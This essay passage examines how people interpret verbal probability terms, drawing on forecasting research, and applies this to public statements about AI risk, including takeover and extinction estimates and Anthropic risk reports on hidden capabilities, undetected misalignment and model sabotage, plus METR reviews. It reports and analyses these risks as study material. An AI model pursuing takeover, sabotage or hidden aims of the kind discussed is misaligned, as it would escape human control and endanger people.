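A word's meaning also depends on what it describes. *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (Weber and Hilton, 1990) reports an experiment in which people were asked what number a doctor had in mind when describing the chance of a medical condition. The doctor used the same phrases, such as "slight chance", for warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, according to *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003). People's answers depended on how common they thought the condition was and on how serious it was.

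A base rate is how often something happens in general. People expect common events, so they give the same word a higher number when it describes one. A "good chance" of rain means a higher probability in a wet month than in a dry one. People also tend to give a higher number when the event is severe, perhaps because they suspect a doctor of softening bad news. For a disease that is both rare and grave, the two effects work against each other. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor base rates explained.

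Experience with probabilities does little to stop base rates from affecting how people interpret verbal terms. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, gave professional weather forecasters statements about medical situations. The forecasters took neutral and high terms, such as "possible" and "usually", to mean much higher probabilities when the base rate was higher. Even when an official scale defines a term, then, readers' existing beliefs about an event can still affect how they interpret it.

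Context also affects how people respond to numbers. Patt and Schrag describe an experiment in which people learned the numerical chance of catching malaria on a trip. Those travelling to Calcutta later remembered a higher number than those travelling to Honolulu. Windschitl and Weber (1999), in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, attribute such effects partly to association, because a danger feels more certain in a place that seems typical of it. People may worry more about the same 30% in one city than in another, but they can still look the number up again, which they can't do if they were told only that something was "quite possible".

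Listeners also interpret the same number differently. Ho and colleagues note that people may take "70%" to mean exactly 70%, about 70%, at least 70% or at most 70%. Writing "about 70%" or "between 60 and 80%" removes most of this ambiguity. Vague descriptions of the event are a separate problem. Two people who agree on the chance of a "large abrupt" change in ocean currents may still disagree about what would count as one.

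### Probability and confidence

A single number can also suggest more knowledge than its author has. Budescu and colleagues explain that the IPCC chose words partly because its authors' estimates may differ widely and one figure would hide the disagreement. However, they suspected that readers' interpretations of the words varied more than the scientists' estimates did. They recommended fitting a range to the evidence for each claim, such as "likely (66–85%)" for one finding and "likely (80–90%)" for a better-supported one. In their study, people who saw narrower ranges beside "very likely" gave ranges 11 percentage points wide, compared with 23 for people who saw the IPCC's standard range.

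A range in brackets can mislead, though, if it only defines the word. An analyst who writes "likely (55–80%)" may be quoting the official scale while putting the chance at 75%, give or take 3 points, and the reader can't tell. The analyst could avoid this by leaving out the word and giving a best estimate with a range for this particular event. Some direct support comes from Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, who found in 2015 that readers interpreted ranges more consistently when they also had a best estimate.

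Even a probability range leaves out the reasons behind it. Mauboussin and Callahan recommend that investors use Friedman and Zeckhauser's framework for analytic confidence, which is the soundness of the basis for a probability. The framework has three parts: the reliability of the evidence, how far reasonable people could differ, and how much new information would be likely to change the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser ran experiments in which each part affected people's decisions.

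A conclusion can be judged likely but held with low confidence. In February 2023, news reports said that the US Energy Department had concluded with "low confidence" that the Covid pandemic "most likely" came from a laboratory leak. Mauboussin and Callahan interpret this as a probability above 50% with a wide range of reasonable estimates around it. A reader who remembers only "most likely" will think the case is stronger than the department did, and one who remembers only "low confidence" may think the department doubted the leak.

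How much information a forecaster has is a poor guide to how confident they should be. Mauboussin and Callahan describe an experiment in which people betting on college football games grew more confident as they learned more about the teams, but their predictions got no more accurate. Forecasters who state their confidence should therefore also give their evidence and what could change the estimate, because their feeling of certainty may reflect only how much they have read.

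Suppose a commander should launch a raid if the hostages are more than 50% likely to be in a building, and two analysts put the chance at 60%. The first has good evidence and expects to learn nothing new. The second relies on one informant, but expects a drone flight tomorrow to move the estimate to either 90% or 30%, with equal chances. If the commander must decide tonight, the two estimates support the same decision. If waiting a day would do little harm, the commander should go ahead on the first analyst's estimate but wait for the drone on the second's. The commander could not tell these cases apart from "60%" or "likely" alone.

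## Numbers in forecasting and in statements about AI risk

After many such raids, the commander will want to score the analysts' estimates to see which analyst to trust. A Brier score requires a number, so if an analyst said "likely", someone has to choose a number afterwards. The Mauboussins' 90% range for "likely" ran from 55 to 90%, and the two ends give very different scores.

| Reading of "likely" | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
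|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

On the Brier score, lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose an analyst calls ten events "likely" and seven of them happen. A forecaster who had said 70% each time would be perfectly calibrated and would average 0.21. If the analyst interprets "likely" as 90% for the events that happened and 55% for those that didn't, the average falls to about 0.10. This score looks twice as good but is meaningless, because the analyst chose the numbers after learning the outcomes.

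Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, argues that vague wording protects the speaker. A commentator who says that a war "could well" break out can take credit if it does, and can point out that "could" is not "will" if it doesn't. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) presents tournaments as a remedy, because entrants have to give numbers.

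Speakers don't always intend this protection, and it doesn't always help them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. Their report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". David Gray, the general who wrote it, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. In 1977, Gray still regretted leaving out the figure. Like Kent's story about Yugoslavia, this one probably depends on memory.

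Holding forecasters accountable requires many forecasts about events defined so clearly that nobody can argue over whether they occurred. Even if the Joint Chiefs had given a number, that single forecast wouldn't have made them accountable, because events with a 30% chance do happen.

### What rounding costs a forecaster

From 2011, the Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers to make forecasts of that kind in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 of these volunteers made on 380 questions.

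Friedman and colleagues tested how much accuracy the forecasts would lose if the forecasters had used words instead of numbers. They divided the probability scale into steps, replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its step, and recalculated the Brier scores. Two steps stood for phrases such as "we assess", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Three steps stood for low, moderate and high confidence, which readers often take as probabilities. With three steps, every forecast from 67 to 100% became 83.3%. They also tried seven equal steps and the seven unequal steps of the official American scale.

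The table gives the average percentage by which rounding worsened each group's scores.

| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Official US scale | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
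| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The project calls the top 2% of performers each year superforecasters. Their losses look enormous partly because their scores were already so low. If a superforecaster gives 98% to an event that happens, the score is 0.0004. Two steps turn the 98% into 75% and raise the score to 0.0625, about 156 times as large. A few questions like this pull the average up. On the median question, two steps made superforecasters' scores 142% worse.

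Forecasters lost much less accuracy by using the official American scale than its critics might expect. Most lost under 1%, and superforecasters lost 6%, because the scale's narrow end steps keep 97% apart from 90%. This is a good result for words, provided that the reader knows the scale and takes each term to mean the middle of its range, which readers in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues often did not do. The tournament figures leave out what is lost when readers misunderstand a term.

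These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiment in which military officials scored worse with percentages than with words. The tournament didn't assign anyone to use words, so we can't tell how the same people would have done with them. Practice may explain much of the difference. The analysis covered only people who made at least 25 predictions in a year, while the officials answered their questions in one sitting. A randomly assigned hour of training in probability also increased the number of steps that forecasters could usefully distinguish. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once Friedman and colleagues took forecasting skill into account. The average superforecaster could use about 11 steps.

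Two details matter when applying this evidence to AI risk. First, rounding forecasts below about 14% or above 86% to a middle value slightly improved the whole group's score on the median question, but it made superforecasters' scores on such forecasts 32% worse. So the difference between 2% and 9% is informative when a proven forecaster gives the figure, but perhaps not when other people do. Second, the average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues found that precision improved scores at every horizon in their data, but none of their forecasts looked several years ahead.

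### What statements about AI risk leave open

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, and helped invent the training of AI models on human feedback. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term". He added that the industry was not on track to reduce this risk to "an acceptable level" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). A reader can't tell what probability Christiano had in mind, how soon "very near" is, or what level of risk he would accept.

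Christiano was more exact in November, in a series of lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported his warning of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. On its own, "high risk" could mean 10% or 80%, but *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) includes more of the lecture. Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions that matter on Earth, when a person who tried to stop them would have as little effect as one who tried to stop the US military. He said that if development continues as fast as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He hoped that governments would slow development and thought the risk would be "exceptionally high" even then, but he gave no number for that case.

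Not every report kept the coin-flip odds of an AI takeover. Gibbs wrote that AI "may try to take over" within three years. Kucharski's participants gave "may happen" a median of 40%, which is close to 50%, but AI could try to take over and fail. Wells's own subheading was that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had said it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover. If "reasonably likely" means 60%, a 50% chance of takeover gives a 30% chance of many deaths. That is too low for "probably", and "many" people could be fewer than "most". Christiano also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which could be true even at 30% if every other cause were less likely.

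A week later, Christiano told Patel in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the chance of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that it would be well over 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported the comparison as a figure of about 10%, although someone who believed the risk was 6% or 15% could have made the same comparison. Constantin also noted that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

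Because Christiano gave numbers, readers can check whether his two statements are consistent, which they couldn't do if he had said only "high risk" and "meaningful risk". A 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year if the risk is the same each year. That is consistent with "significantly more than" 10% for the first year at full speed, especially as he told the Toronto audience that much of the risk lay further out.

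In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the danger of human extinction, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and gave a number for the risk from the start. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", according to Fortune (2026).

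Hubinger's sentence names the event and the date, and extinction is about as clear as an event can be. But "greater than 10 percent" is only a lower limit, so someone who believed 11% or 70% could have written it. It also omits the conditions, such as whether governments step in or companies keep to their present pace. He did say that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* included that distinction. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) changed the lower limit to a flat 10% and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in Hubinger's sentence.

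Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hubinger's figure beside older ones from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The table shows that these figures have little in common.

| Speaker | Event | Deadline | Chance | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, lecture | AI takeover | Three years | About 50% | Development at full speed |
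| Christiano, interview | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None; higher at full speed |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | None stated |
| Hinton | AI causes human extinction | None reported | 10–20% | None reported |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 25% | None reported |

Amodei's 25% is for things going really badly, and Hinton's 10 to 20% is for human extinction. One person could hold both views, because things can go really badly without people dying out. Christiano's 50% and Hubinger's 10% are compatible for the same reason. Christiano considered a takeover a disaster even if people survived it, because they would no longer govern themselves. Reporters often call all such figures "p(doom)", which Axios describes as a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe. Two people with different p(doom) figures may therefore be disagreeing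 about what counts as doom.

Axios also points out that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders hear it as they would a 10% chance of a plane crashing, and nobody would board that plane. The outsiders' reading seems fair. If someone really believes the probability is 10%, being very unsure why doesn't make the danger smaller. But if the speaker means "I have no idea, though it isn't negligible", a range from 1 to 40% would be more accurate.

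### What "low" means in a company's risk report

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which use words to express how likely their main claims are. *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that Anthropic's models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities. It calls severe misalignment that shows up everywhere but nobody has noticed "very unlikely". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report also uses "somewhat unlikely", a term that is not in the official US, British or IPCC scales.

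Four arguments support the "very unlikely" claim. Two conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Whether they add up to "very unlikely" depends on how far they overlap. If someone starts at even odds and each argument alone would bring the chance down to 25%, the four together bring it to about 1% if they are fully independent, but leave it at 25% if they all draw on the same evidence. With numbers for each step, a critic could say exactly where the reasoning fails.

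The word "low" is also ambiguous because the report applies it to more than one quantity. It describes both the "expected harm" from known misalignment and the "risk" from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. Expected harm is usually the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths has the same expected harm as a certainty of a thousand deaths. A reader who takes "low" to mean improbable would be right about the billion deaths but badly wrong about the thousand.

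Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised its broad estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). The new wording doesn't show how much the estimate rose. By Mosteller and Youtz's rule that "very" halves the distance to the end of the scale, dropping the word would double the chance. Anthropic might have meant a rise of that size, such as from 0.1% to 0.2%, or a much larger one, such as from 0.1% to 3%.

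METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

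So the reviewers accepted the probability term but trusted the basis for it much less, which is the difference between a probability and analytic confidence. It also matters why a risk is low. If it is low because models can't yet do much, it will rise as they improve. The review was a light one, in which Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but the reviewers said that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

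METR reached a similar verdict on the risk that AI might automate research too quickly. Anthropic called this risk "very low" in the February edition of its Risk Report, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that claim inadequately supported. In its review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "low" but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

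The company and the reviewers may agree that a risk is "low" while meaning different probabilities, as Kent's colleagues did with "serious possibility." If the company means one in a thousand and the reviewers mean one in fifty, the reviewers' estimate is twenty times the company's. For a catastrophe, that difference could determine whether the company should release the model.

### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

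The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that probabilities of extinction from AI have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from a reference class of millions of earlier drivers. An astronomer can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth from a model of its orbit. A weather forecaster has a track record. Someone who estimates the chance of extinction from AI has no reference class, no accepted model and no track record of similar forecasts.

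Much of this objection is right, but it applies equally to words. If nobody has grounds for saying 10%, nobody has grounds for saying "high risk" or "low risk" either, since those are also claims about probability. Someone who accepts the objection in full should use Kent's unmodified "possible", which he reserved for cases where the evidence supports no odds. Narayanan and Kapoor can still answer that "10%" looks more scientific than "high" and may carry more weight with a government than it deserves.

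John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both doubted that anyone could calculate probabilities for events that lack a reference class. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) reply that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it counts as unique depends on how one defines the class. No two elections or wars are alike, yet the tournament forecasters gave useful probabilities for them. This shows that forecasters can do without a large set of near-identical cases, but not that the same skill extends to an event many years away and unlike anything in the record.

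The objection that these forecasts have no track record is harder to answer, because even a clear outcome would reveal very little. Suppose one forecaster puts extinction by 2036 at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and an observer trusts them equally. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives, the 10% forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the other gets 0.0001, but both expected survival, so the observer's trust in the 10% forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 48%.

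Forecasts of earlier steps are much easier to test. Christiano told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. By November 2027 people should be able to tell whether it has arrived, provided they agree on what counts. If it has, his forecast scores 0.44 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.90. That outcome would favour Christiano's estimate by nearly seven to one. If development continues at the same pace and superintelligence doesn't arrive, he scores 0.11 and the other forecaster scores 0.0025, which would count modestly against him. Neither result would show whether people could control such a system, and someone who predicts the pace of technology well may still be bad at predicting its effects.

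Breaking the forecast into steps also gives a rough model. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one-third chance of arriving within the year, then a 10% chance of takeover implies about a 30% chance of losing control once superintelligence exists. The true implied figure is probably different, because Christiano allowed for some slowing down in his 10% estimate but not in his one-third estimate. A critic can still ask why the figure should be 30% and not 3%. The answer depends on how well people can control AI, and there is at least some evidence about that.

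The weak grounds for these estimates matter more for some decisions than for others. If a safety test is worth running whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, people who put the chance at 2% and people who put it at 30% should both want the test. If halting development is worthwhile only above 15%, they will disagree, and a government would need better reasons for its estimate than anyone has yet given.
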